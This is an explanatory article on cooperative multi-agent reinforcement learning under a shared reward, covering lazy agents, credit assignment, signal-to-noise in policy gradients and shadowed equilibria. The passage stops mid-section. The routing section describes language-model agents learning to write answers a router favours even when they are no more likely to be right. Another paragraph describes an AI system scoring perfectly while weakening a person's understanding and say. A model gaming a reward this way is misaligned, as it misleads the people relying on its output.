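# What happens when stronger and weaker agents are trained on a shared reward

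## What does it mean for unequal agents to share one reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward next time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and all receive the same reward, which measures what the team achieved. A shared reward is convenient because counting a team's goals is usually much easier than working out how much each player contributed to them. But it ignores differences in ability between the agents, which can have odd effects on the weaker ones.

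The usual illustration is a soccer team of two players whose shared reward is the number of goals. One player has become the better scorer. The other player's shots have much worse outcomes on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which is about splitting a team's value into a part for each agent, gives this example in a footnote and credits it to Hausknecht's *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

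Neither player is doing anything wrong as measured by the shared reward. The team probably scores more goals, at least for now, when the weaker player leaves the shooting to the stronger one. But the weaker player no longer gets the practice that might have improved its shots, and it still won't shoot if a coach later moves it to another team.

### How agents learn from a team's result

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the field by its single joint reward. The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, a set of actions and observations for each agent, and one reward function R(s, a), where s is the current state and a lists what all the agents do at that moment. Each agent acts on its own history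 of observations and actions. A joint policy is a set of such rules of behaviour, one per agent, and the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. J ranks joint policies only by the team's total reward. If one agent can collect the whole total alone, J is the same whether its partner works or stands still. If the partner's work would get in the way, J is higher when the partner stands still.

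Many systems look for a good joint policy by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The simplest version is REINFORCE. With a baseline added, and written for agent i of a team, its update is:

ψᵢ ← ψᵢ + α γᵗ (G − b) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here ψᵢ is the agent's adjustable parameters, α is the step size, hᵢ is what the agent has seen and done so far, G is the reward the team collects from this moment on, and b is a baseline, often an estimate of the expected return. The update makes the action aᵢ more likely if G exceeds b and less likely if G is below b. The last factor involves only agent i, but G is the same for every agent.

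Suppose the stronger soccer player scores from 40% of its shots and the weaker from 10%. When the weaker player has the ball, it shoots half the time and otherwise passes to its partner, who shoots. The average return is then 0.25 goals. A shot by the weaker player returns 0.10 goals, 0.15 below the average, and a pass returns 0.40, 0.15 above it. On average, the update therefore makes the weaker player shoot less and pass more. The formula doesn't account for how much the weaker player's shooting might improve with practice.

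A separate difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a joint result. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that with a single agent, the problem is to identify which of its past actions mattered. A team also has to identify whose actions mattered. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, notes that the same shared reward follows a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect. In football, for example, if the stronger player scores while the weaker one is wandering near the corner flag, the shared reward reinforces the weaker player's wandering.

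One old remedy is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 1999. It is what the team actually earned, less what it would have earned if the agent had done nothing. Rewards of this general kind, which subtract the result expected without the agent's action, are called counterfactual credit. Counterfactual credit would stop training from reinforcing wandering about. It would still discourage the weaker player from shooting, because in the invented figures a shot instead of a pass really does lose the team 0.30 goals. Bad credit assignment and a real gap in skill can therefore both produce an idle player, and fixing one may not fix the other.

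### Unequal at what?

A capability asymmetry is a lasting difference between partners in task skill, learning speed, information or available actions. The soccer players differ in skill. If one also improves more from the same number of games, they differ in learning speed too, and a small early lead can grow into a large one. In Hausknecht's "blind soccer" task, the players differ in information and available actions, and neither is simply better. One can hear but not see, and the other can see but not move, so the sighted player has to send messages that guide its partner to the ball.

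Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator shows how complicated differences in available actions can be. Hand crews clear the fuel from one cell of the map at a time, bulldozers clear up to three, and an aircraft can wet a block of up to nine. However, the aircraft needs water and may not drop it within one cell of a ground unit. A hand crew, the least powerful unit by area treated, can therefore block the aircraft, the most powerful, by standing too close to the drop site.

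How much this matters depends on the task. In a substitutable task, only one agent needs to succeed, as when two people at home hear the doorbell and either can open the door. In a complementary task, both must succeed, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. Even a strong, careful carrier cannot make up for a partner who lets go. If the agents succeed independently with probabilities p and q, the team succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) in a substitutable task and pq in a complementary one.

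Real tasks usually mix the two. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises this by treating the team's reward as a sum of pieces, each available only if a particular subset of agents cooperates. In soccer, one player can dribble past an empty defence and score alone, while scoring from a cross and a header takes two. Counterfactual credit can be zero in both kinds of task, for different reasons. When agents duplicate each other's work, removing one doesn't change the reward, so each may get no credit. When a reward needs several agents at once, an agent that does its part gets no credit if the others don't do theirs, even though its action was right.

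### Carrying, domination and exploitation

Researchers call an agent lazy if it contributes little after training while its team still earns reward, even if it has no motive to avoid work. Sunehag and colleagues use the term for an agent that training discourages from learning because its exploration would hinder a partner that already has a useful policy. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) instead uses "laziness" to mean that badly behaving agents receive positive rewards because others behave well. Both routes to idleness appeared in the soccer case.

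There is also some doubt about what causes the lazy agent. Sunehag and colleagues attribute it to partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the situation, and Kapoor (2018) repeats this explanation in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Partial observability surely makes it harder for an agent to connect its own actions with the reward. But it does not seem necessary in the soccer example, because a weaker player who could see the whole pitch would still learn to stop shooting.

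Carrying describes both agents in a pair, one that produces nearly all of the team's result and a partner that is idle or redundant. A team of five with one lazy member has no carrier if the other four divide the work evenly. Domination means that one agent takes over decisions, resources or roles that its partner could have used. The dominated partner may still be busy, and the dominating agent need not be the more capable one, as the hand crew parked under the aircraft shows. Exploitation means that one agent gains by making its partner worse off, as measured by burdens or aims that the shared reward leaves out.

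That last definition may look impossible to satisfy. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts situations by how far the parties' interests agree. Games of pure common interest, in which any gain for one agent goes with a gain for the others, are at one extreme. Agents with a shared reward are in that position by construction, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" that avoids much harder problems of cooperation. This is correct as far as the rewarded result goes, because no agent can gain by making the team lose, and the agents have no reason to bargain over the reward when each receives all of it.

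But the agents agree only on what the reward measures. It often leaves out effort. Two colleagues with a joint bonus for a finished report both want it finished, but each would rather the other stayed late. The reward also leaves out learning, since a goal counts the same whether or not the weaker player learned anything from the attack. Each agent is also part of the conditions under which the other learns. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about cooperative training in general. A partner who never tries anything risky may suit one agent's learning, but that caution may be bad for the partner's own learning. Finally, people nearly always have aims that nobody wrote into the reward, though simulated soccer players don't.

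### Telling specialisation from distortion

An idle or narrow agent is not by itself a sign of trouble. Goalkeepers seldom score. Sunehag and colleagues remark that identical behaviour across agents is undesirable when a system needs specialised roles, and their design allows for giving each agent a label for its role. Three questions help to separate a sensible division of labour from a distortion:

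1. Does the team earn less than it could?
2. Does the weaker agent end up less able, alone or with other partners?
3. Do the partner's aims outside the reward suffer?

The question of whether the team earns as much as it could is the only one that researchers could answer from the shared reward, and even that answer depends on whether "could" means with the players' present skills or after more training. At present skill levels, the soccer team may do best when the weaker player never shoots. After both players have practiced for a season, the team might do better with two scorers, whom defenders would find harder to mark. The best possible score is also usually unknown. Amato points out that solving a Dec-POMDP optimally takes, in the worst case, time that grows essentially doubly exponentially. In practice, researchers have to compare a team with a more modest baseline, such as the same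 team trained by another method or the stronger agent working alone.

Finding out what has happened to the weaker agent's ability requires testing it apart from its training partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes self-play as agents training together and being evaluated together. A partner that covers for a weakness in training therefore covers for it in the evaluation too. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) separates the team's performance from the agents' individual capabilities. One demanding check is zero-shot cooperation, which means working with a partner the agent never met in training. The fair comparison is with the same agent after an equal amount of training alone or with an equally capable partner. Any specialisation brings some loss of breadth, so the answer will often be a matter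 of degree. But a specialised agent can still do its own job with a new partner, unlike an agent that has learned to leave that job to others.

Aims outside the reward are the hardest to check because the training record doesn't measure them, so an evaluator must first find out what the partner wanted. This may be the most important question when the team includes a person. It doesn't arise for agents with no aims beyond their reward, and a team of such agents can be distorted only in the reward it earns or in its members' abilities.

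### Why the question has become practical

For years these were questions about simulated games, but they are starting to apply to language models. *TeamGym* (2026) describes AI agents as still primarily trained and benchmarked in isolation, and introduces an environment for training teams of language models. In its own training, the reward depended only on the team's final decision. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) puts a "CEO" agent in charge of up to eight specialists and trains every agent on one collective signal, without estimating what each contributed. The agents all run on the same model, so they differ more in information and available actions than in underlying skill, but the CEO decides which tools each specialist has and can dismiss any of them.

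Developers disagree on how far to rely on a team reward alone. According to Zarov and colleagues, the makers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that hands out the work and froze the rest, citing ambiguity about which agents deserved credit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a reward that combines task performance with a bonus for delegation and communication and a penalty for delay. Zarov and colleagues use a deadline for a related reason. A shared reward does not by itself encourage speed, so anyone who wants a fast team has to build speed into the training some other way.

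People who work beside an AI system are harder to accommodate, because nobody can add all of their wishes to a reward function. Dafoe and colleagues write that a human and a machine have pure common interest when alignment succeeds, meaning that the machine's preferences are as the human intends. A shared score for the finished work is a much weaker condition. The person may also want to understand the work, have a say in it, and be able to do it without the machine next year, and an AI system could get a perfect score while making all of these harder.

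## Why does a strong partner weaken the other agent's learning signal?

A policy gradient updates an agent's policy in the direction that raises the team's expected reward, and the updates are larger when the reward rises more steeply. How fast a weak agent learns therefore depends on how much its improvement would raise that reward, and a strong partner can make that increase very small.

Let the strong agent succeed with probability p and the weak one with probability q, independently. If a completed task earns the team 1, the expected reward J is the team's chance of success. On a substitutable task, J and its slope in q are:

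J = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q),  ∂J/∂q = 1 − p

On a complementary task they are:

J = pq,  ∂J/∂q = p

A strong partner weakens the weak agent's learning signal on substitutable tasks and strengthens it on complementary ones. With p = 0.9, raising q by ten percentage points adds one point to the team's success rate on the substitutable task and nine points on the complementary one. On a substitutable task, such as opening the door when two people are home, the weak agent's effort matters only if the strong agent fails. On a complementary task, such as carrying a sofa together, it matters only if the strong agent succeeds, which it nearly always does.

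On the substitutable task, a small lead also tends to grow, because the strong agent's own slope, 1 − q, is larger than the weak agent's, 1 − p. If both agents follow their exact slopes at the same speed, the gap p − q widens in proportion to its size until the strong agent always succeeds and the weak agent's slope is zero. The quantity (1 − q)² − (1 − p)² stays constant, so a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.5 ends at 1 and about 0.51. On the complementary task, the weak agent has the larger slope, so the gap shrinks and both agents end at 1. A neural network adjusts something closer to log-odds than to the success probability itself, so in practice the strong agent never quite reaches certainty, but on the substitutable task its log-odds still rise p/q times as fast as its partner's.

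The gradient is correctly small because improving the weak agent adds little to this team's success rate. At p = 0.99, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts that rate only from 99.5% to 99.9%. This improvement could still matter a great deal if the weak agent is a backup pilot, since failures fall from five in a thousand to one in a thousand. But a reward that counts successes gives those four prevented failures no extra weight.

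### How many episodes the weak agent needs

An agent has to estimate its slope from episodes, and the estimates are noisy. The signal-to-noise ratio measures this as the mean of the estimate divided by its standard deviation. At a ratio of one, the typical error is as large as the signal.

Let the weak agent's success be a coin flip, so q = 0.5, and let it learn q by policy gradient on the substitutable task. The factor ∇ log π is 1/q = 2 after a success and −1/(1 − q) = −2 after a failure, and the agent multiplies it by the team's reward. With a partner at p = 0.9 and no baseline, an episode can go three ways:

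| Weak agent | Partner | Probability | Team reward | Estimate of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds or fails | 0.50 | 1 | +2 |
| fails | succeeds | 0.45 | 1 | −2 |
| fails | fails | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The mean estimate is 0.50 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.10, which matches 1 − p. The mean square is 0.95 × 4 = 3.80, so the variance is 3.80 − 0.10² = 3.79. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, so the ratio reaches one when 3.79/n = 0.10², or n = 379. This takes so many episodes because the reward reinforces the weak agent's failures almost as often as its successes, in 45% of episodes compared with 50%.

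The same calculation for other partners and baselines gives these numbers of episodes:

| Task and baseline | Formula | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable, no baseline | 2(1 + p)/(1 − p)² − 1 | 11 | 379 | 39,799 |
| Substitutable, mean reward subtracted | 2p/(1 − p) | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| Substitutable, best baseline that uses the partner's result | p/(1 − p) | 1 | 9 | 99 |
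| Complementary, no baseline | 2/p − 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

Subtracting the mean reward is trivial, and at p = 0.99 it cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of 200. Making the baseline depend on the partner's result then only halves what is left. If the partner succeeds, the team gets 1 whatever the weak agent does, so the baseline is 1 and the update is zero. If the partner fails, the baseline is 0.5. The weak agent's success then gives an update of (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 and its failure gives (0 − 0.5) × (−2) = 1, so every such episode pushes it toward success by the same amount. The only remaining noise is in how often the partner fails, which at p = 0.99 is once in a hundred episodes.

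Better credit assignment removes noise, but it can't restore a signal the strong partner has weakened. The old difference reward, which here subtracts what the partner would have earned alone, does no better than the mean. It needs 3, 19 and 199 episodes because it gives the weak agent no update when both agents fail.

### Noise from larger teams

Unreliable partners can also weaken an agent's learning signal. Lowe, Wu and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 only if all of them choose 1. (The paper's proposition also rewards unanimous zeros, but that makes the true gradient zero at the starting point. The proof uses the version given here.) A gradient estimate from a single episode points the right way with probability 0.5 to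 the power N, or 1 in 1,024 for ten agents, and is otherwise zero. The variance of the estimate falls as the team grows, but its mean falls faster.

In the terms of the table above, each agent needs 2ᴺ − 1 episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of one, or 1,023 in a team of ten. Because the task is complementary, an agent with strong partners would need far fewer episodes. If the other nine agents already chose 1 with probability 0.99, the tenth would need about 1.2.

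Lowe and colleagues saw a similar problem in a simulated task where a speaker knows which coloured landmark is the target and a listener has to go there. If the speaker names the right colour and the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker loses reward for a correct action. Listeners reached the target in 13.6% of episodes when trained with REINFORCE and in 84.0% when trained with the team's own method. That method gives each agent a critic, a learned estimate of future reward that takes every agent's actions as input. The critic's estimates can therefore distinguish a bad message from a good one that the listener ignored.

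Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise partners can add in general. They compared an agent that learns from the value of everyone's joint action with one that learns from a value already averaged over its partners' actions. The extra variance is at most

B²/(1 − γ²) × Σⱼ εⱼ²

where the sum runs over the partners, εⱼ is the most that one action by partner j can change the expected return, and B is the largest possible size of the agent's own ∇ log π. With equally influential partners, the bound grows in proportion to their number.

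A partner whose actions matter more adds more to this bound, but the bound describes the worst case, so strong partners are not necessarily noisy. A partner that succeeds with probability p = 0.99 hardly varies, so the weak agent's main problems are a small signal and, without a baseline, a large constant reward that has nothing to do with its own actions.

The bound loses its dependence on the number of partners once the agent subtracts a counterfactual baseline, the expected return averaged over its own possible actions while its partners' actions stay fixed. Foerster and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2018 in a method called COMA. It leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration, and Kuba and colleagues point out that this can be large when one agent can undo its collaborators' errors with a single action. A weak agent on a substitutable task is in that position whenever the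 strong one fails. They derive the baseline with the lowest possible variance, which weights the value Q of each possible action by the squared size of ∇ log π:

b* = E[ Q ‖∇ log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log π‖² ]

The two baselines are the same for a coin-flipping agent but differ when the agent is very weak. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.9, reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of one takes about 80 episodes with the counterfactual baseline, while it still takes 9 with the best baseline. The gains vary in practice. An approximation to the best baseline cut the standard deviation of the gradient's size by about two thirds on one map of the battle game StarCraft, but only slightly on several simulated robots.

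Later researchers disagree on how far credit assignment can solve the problem of team size. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kapoor, Freed et al., 2024) also finds a bound that grows roughly linearly with the team, and reduces the noise by leaving out teammates whose future rewards the agent's action does not affect. That should help an agent whose teammates are far away on the map, but not one whose partner is doing the same job. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) argues that counterfactual baselines and similar methods still leave noise that grows with the number of agents. The apparent conflict with the 2021 theorem arises because the theorem assumes exact values, whereas a real critic has to learn them from the same noisy reward.

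Yang and Liu instead give each agent guidance that the shared reward doesn't contain. In cloud computing, for example, queueing theory describes how evenly the servers should share the load, so each agent can calculate whether its action moved the system toward that state. Training converged within ten episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. The approach requires a model of the desired state, which few tasks have.

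### Paying only the agent whose answer is used

Rewarding only the agent that did the work may seem simpler than sharing the reward. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) examine this option for language models in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Several models answer the same question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Under shared reward, every model receives it, while under "winner-take-all" only the model that wrote the chosen answer does.

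Shared reward provably gives each model the gradient of the whole system's expected reward on average, but each update is noisy because it also reflects randomness in the other models and the router. Winner-take-all reward is biased because it trains a model to maximise the reward it receives when the router picks it. The bias equals the reward that the model takes from its competitors.

In their example, two agents have each written an answer, and the router picks agent 1's with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1. Agent 1's contribution is the system's average reward minus what the system would earn with agent 2 alone:

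| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pay to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both answers are right, agent 1 contributes nothing, because the system would get a reward of 1 without it. Winner-take-all still gives it 0.8 on average. When agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, the system gets 0.2 instead of 1, but winner-take-all doesn't penalise agent 1 for the lost 0.8. In every row, agent 1's reward is its contribution plus the reward it took from agent 2. If the router chooses based on what the answers contain, agents therefore have an incentive to dominate, since an agent can raise its reward by writing answers the router is more likely to choose, even if they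 are no more likely to be right. If the router's choice doesn't depend on what the answers contain, the bias disappears.

The table shows only agent 1's contributions. The same calculation for agent 2 gives 0.2 when it alone is right and −0.2 when it alone is wrong, a quarter of the size of agent 1's. A router that prefers the stronger agent therefore shrinks the weaker one's signal, much as the factor 1 − p does, and measuring contributions accurately will not make it larger.

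Shared reward is noisy and winner-take-all is biased, so Ben-Gal and Tong look for a signal that avoids both problems. Subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so contribution signals built this way can help only by lowering noise. The noise has three parts: a floor that no such signal can remove, the noise added by the gap between the chosen baseline and the best one, and any error from estimating the contribution. In the coin-flip example, the row for the best baseline shows the floor.

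The experiment used copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics problems. Each copy had its own trainable parameters and instructions. With three agents, the exact contribution was 0.37 times as noisy as shared reward, but computing it requires grading answers that the router didn't pick. An estimate from the picked answers alone was 1.9 times as noisy as shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy later. This is because the estimate divides by the probability of picking each answer, and a confident router makes some of those probabilities tiny. The estimate was worst for the agent that the router picked most, at 38.8 times the noise of shared reward, because measuring that agent's contribution requires knowing how the others would have done without it, and the router rarely picks their answers.

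A modified signal without that division had 0.73 times the noise of shared reward, but it didn't improve training. Over seven runs with three agents, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the modified signal, 4.6 with shared reward and 3.4 with the noisy estimate. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Noise affected training in a team of nine agents. Copies of the same agent learned from different signals in the same team, while the router picked answers uniformly at random. The contribution signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 copies trained on shared reward ended more than five points below the untrained model, while none of the copies trained on the contribution signal did. The contribution signal also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons. That lead could have been chance, but the random router had removed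 the bias that winner-take-all normally has. In eight small simulated systems whose router judged the answers, winner-take-all always finished below shared reward, achieving 85% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 99% for shared reward.

These experiments provide little evidence about large gaps in ability, because the untrained agents all solved between 51% and 61% of the problems. Also, a random router takes one answer in nine from each of the nine agents, however good the others are, so a strong partner can't weaken another agent's learning signal. The nine-agent result is good evidence that contribution signals remove noise, but it doesn't test whether they help an agent with a much stronger partner. Other researchers have, however, tried counterfactual credit on pairs of language models.

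### Why the weak agent may stop practising

So far the weak agent has attempted the task every time. Usually it can also leave the task to its partner, like the soccer player who passes instead of shooting. Let s be the probability that the weaker player shoots when it has the ball and k the probability that its shot scores. A pass still leads to a goal 40% of the time, so:

J = sk + 0.4(1 − s),  ∂J/∂k = s,  ∂J/∂s = k − 0.4

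The player's shooting improves in proportion to how often it shoots, but it shoots less and less while its shots are worse than its passes. It becomes a good scorer only if its shots become as good as its passes before it gives up shooting. Suppose, as before, that it starts by shooting half the time and scoring from 10% of its shots. If skill and choice change at the same speed, its scoring rate reaches 40%, matching its passes, while it still shoots two times in five, and both then rise. If skill changes at a quarter of that speed, its scoring rate has reached only about 23% when it gives up shooting. If its partner instead scores from 70% of its shots, the player gives up at about 37%, even when skill changes as fast as choice.

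In general, the player keeps shooting long enough to become good at it only if s√r is larger than the difference in value between a pass and its own shot. Here s is the rate at which it shoots at the start, and r is how fast its skill improves relative to how fast its choice between shooting and passing changes. A stronger partner increases the difference in value, and a player that builds skill more slowly has a smaller r. Both make the player more likely to stop shooting before it becomes good. Perfect credit assignment wouldn't help, because the player is already learning from exact gradients.

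This trap is harder to escape if the strong player also has to change, for example by making runs that draw defenders away from its partner. Fulda and Ventura described the general problem, which they called action shadowing, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (2007). An agent keeps one value estimate for each of its own actions, but the reward depends on what every agent does. An action in the best joint plan can therefore look bad because the agent's partners haven't been doing their part. Fulda and Ventura expected this especially where the reward punishes failed coordination.

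*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) formally defines the resulting trap, called a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is a joint plan that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. One equilibrium shadows another if some agent's departure from the shadowed plan would leave the team worse off than any single agent's departure from the shadowing plan. In the Climb Game, a standard example that *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses, two agents each choose among three actions. The best pair of actions earns 11, but an agent that plays its half of that pair gets −30 or 0 if its partner does something else. If the partner chooses at random, that half earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3. Both agents therefore drift toward a safer action that never earns a negative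 reward.

Agents can settle on a worse pair of actions even without large penalties for failing to coordinate. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes a game in which two agents earn 10 if each chooses its better action, 5 if both choose ordinary actions, and 1 if only one chooses its better action. The better action has a higher expected reward only if the partner chooses its own better action at least 31% of the time. A partner that picks at random among one better action and three ordinary ones does so 25% of the time, so both agents learn to choose ordinary actions and earn 5. After that, an agent that tries its better action alone earns 1.

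A single controller that chose both agents' actions would avoid this difficulty. In a similar game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), such a controller finds the best pair of actions immediately. But sharing information during training is not enough. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a task in which two agents must push a heavy box together, for a reward of 10 at a near destination or 100 at a far one. The agents settled for 10 even with a critic that took both agents' actions as input. Such a critic may assign a higher value to the far destination, but agents rarely learn from that estimate if they rarely push toward it together.

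The agents in each of these games are equally skilled, so applying the results to a weak learner is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. A beginner resembles a partner that explores all the time, except that its errors aren't deliberate and it can't simply stop making them. Matignon and colleagues calculate that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 61% for nine. The other agents can mistake this exploration for a lasting change and adapt to it. If a strong agent learns to rely less on its partner after every mistake, the partner's next attempt also becomes less useful.

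More exploration therefore does not reliably solve the problem. According to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can push a team toward the worse plan where a shadowed equilibrium exists. Another remedy is optimism, in which each agent remembers the best result an action has ever produced and assumes its partners will eventually do their part. Fulda and Ventura note that this works in deterministic environments. But a weak player's shots sometimes go in by chance, and an optimistic player would remember the one that did and keep shooting, whether or not it could improve.

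### When idleness is the right answer

A weak signal alone doesn't show that a team fails the first test for distortion, which is whether it earns less than it could.

Suppose each attempt by the weak agent reduces the team's reward by 0.02, perhaps because it takes time or gets in the way. On the substitutable task, an attempt adds (1 − p)q to the expected reward. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, that is 0.01, which is less than the reduction, so the weak agent should not make attempts for now. If practice could raise q to 0.8, an attempt would add 0.08, and the team would earn 0.06 more per task than with the weak agent idle. A team that never reaches this higher reward fails the first test, as do the agents that settle for 10 when they could have had 100.

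If the weak agent could never do better than q = 0.15, or if its partner succeeded 99% of the time, the weak agent's attempts would lose the team more reward than they gained, however much it practiced. Practice would also lose reward overall if the team had too few tasks left to make up for the early losses. In these cases the team does best when the weak agent stays idle, so idleness is not a sign of a flaw in the training method.

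The idle agent behaves the same way in all these cases, so you can't distinguish them by watching the trained team. One test is to train the weak agent alone until it is competent, return it to its partner, and continue with the shared reward. If the team then settles at a higher score, it was previously stuck at a worse solution. If the agent goes idle again and the score stays where it was, the skill probably doesn't help this team, though it might help with another partner.

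## When do simulated teams leave the work to one agent?

Idle agents seem to appear mostly when a team has more members than the job needs, when each agent learns with its own neural network, and when rewards are rare. They are far from universal, and agents trained only on a team reward have also divided work sensibly and matched the results of methods designed to assign credit. In most of these experiments the agents began with identical abilities, so training created the gap between busy and idle agents.

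### Two players in a maze

The best-known early evidence comes from Sunehag and colleagues, who in 2017 put two players in small grid mazes where each could see only four squares ahead and two to either side. In a task called Fetch, the players collected items at one end of the map and carried them to the other. The team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The best plan was to alternate, so that one player picked up an item while the other delivered one. In one version of the map, a single corridor was the only way across.

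There were three main ways of learning from the team's reward. Independent learners each estimated the value of their own actions. A centralised learner treated the two players as one body and estimated a value for every pair of actions, of which there were 64 because each player had eight. The third method, value decomposition, gave each player its own value function and trained the sum of the two to predict the team's reward:

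Q(h¹, h², a¹, a²) ≈ Q₁(h¹, a¹) + Q₂(h², a²)

Here h is what a player has seen and done so far, and a is its next action. Nobody tells the players which of them earned a reward. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error in the sum, and each network learns to predict the part of the reward that its own observations help to predict. In Fetch, the value for one player rose sharply just before that player delivered an item, so the method had mostly learned which player was earning each reward.

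The centralised learner, a single controller choosing actions for both players, ended with one active player and one lazy one. It had to search 64 pairs of actions at every step of a long task, whereas in a tiny game such a controller can find the best pair immediately. When the second player tried new actions, it could also disrupt a routine that already worked.

Value decomposition clearly beat both alternatives over seven tasks, with ten runs of each, but it did not eliminate lazy agents. On the one-corridor map, a team with separate networks still produced a lazy agent, while a team that shared one network and gave each player a role label learned the task perfectly. With a shared network, both players can use what either one learns, so a lasting gap in skill can't easily form.

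These are older results from small networks, and later methods are much stronger. But better networks don't remove one limit of the additive split. In a one-step task that either player can complete, if the stronger player succeeds with probability p, the best additive fit credits the weaker player with 1 − p for a success. The weaker player's signal therefore shrinks as its partner improves, just as it does under policy gradient.

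### Counting who does the work

A team can score well while one member is idle, so some researchers have counted what each agent does. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) describes a simulated warehouse where four robots carry boxes from a queue to a drop-off station. Each box takes two robots to carry. Every robot gets 2 points when any pair lifts a box, gets 5 when any pair delivers one, and loses 5 when any pair takes one to a decoy station.

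Four independent learners reached a middling score. In one successful episode, some of the robots moved much less than the others, and one carried almost no boxes. No robot could have done all the work alone, but two or three were enough.

The remedy was to give the full team reward to any robot that was holding a box when the reward arrived, and nothing to the others. Robots trained this way carried roughly equal numbers of boxes, and the team's reward over six runs was much higher, so the team had been getting less reward than it could when some robots were idle. However, the counts of movement and boxes come from a single episode per method, and someone had to write the rule by hand for this warehouse.

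In their longer study of the same idea, Pina and colleagues used simulated hunting, tree-cutting and StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one soldier. They made rewards rarer than usual and counted shots over 300 episodes. In a battle with five soldiers on each side, only two of the five independent learners fired at the enemy, and the others roamed around.

They also replaced the hand-written rule with a model that learned from recorded games which agents' observations had led to the reward. It agreed with the rule 87% of the time in the five-soldier battle and 67% of the time in tree-cutting. Most of its errors gave credit to bystanders, which is no worse than an ordinary team reward. All five soldiers learned to shoot when trained with this model.

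Both methods look for a link between an agent and the reward, which is hard to find when rewards are rare. *Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on external states, meaning the world outside the agents. The test is to imagine changing only the agent's action and consider whether the outside world would turn out differently.

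To make agents less lazy, Liu and colleagues add two bonuses to the team reward, one for an agent's own effect on external states and one for its joint effect with teammates. They estimate these effects with a learned model that predicts what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. The method achieved the best results of its time on rare-reward versions of StarCraft and a simulated football game.

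The bonuses are a good way to get agents to try things, but they measure useful work poorly, because an agent can affect the world without helping. Under this definition of laziness, a robot that keeps taking boxes to the decoy station is not lazy, and a player that waits outside a corridor to let its partner through may look lazy even if waiting is the right thing to do.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

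The standard remedies for idle agents are forms of counterfactual credit. The difference reward for agent i is:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here a₋ᵢ is what the other agents did and cᵢ is a default action, such as standing still. COMA, which stands for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, needs no default, because it subtracts its counterfactual baseline instead:

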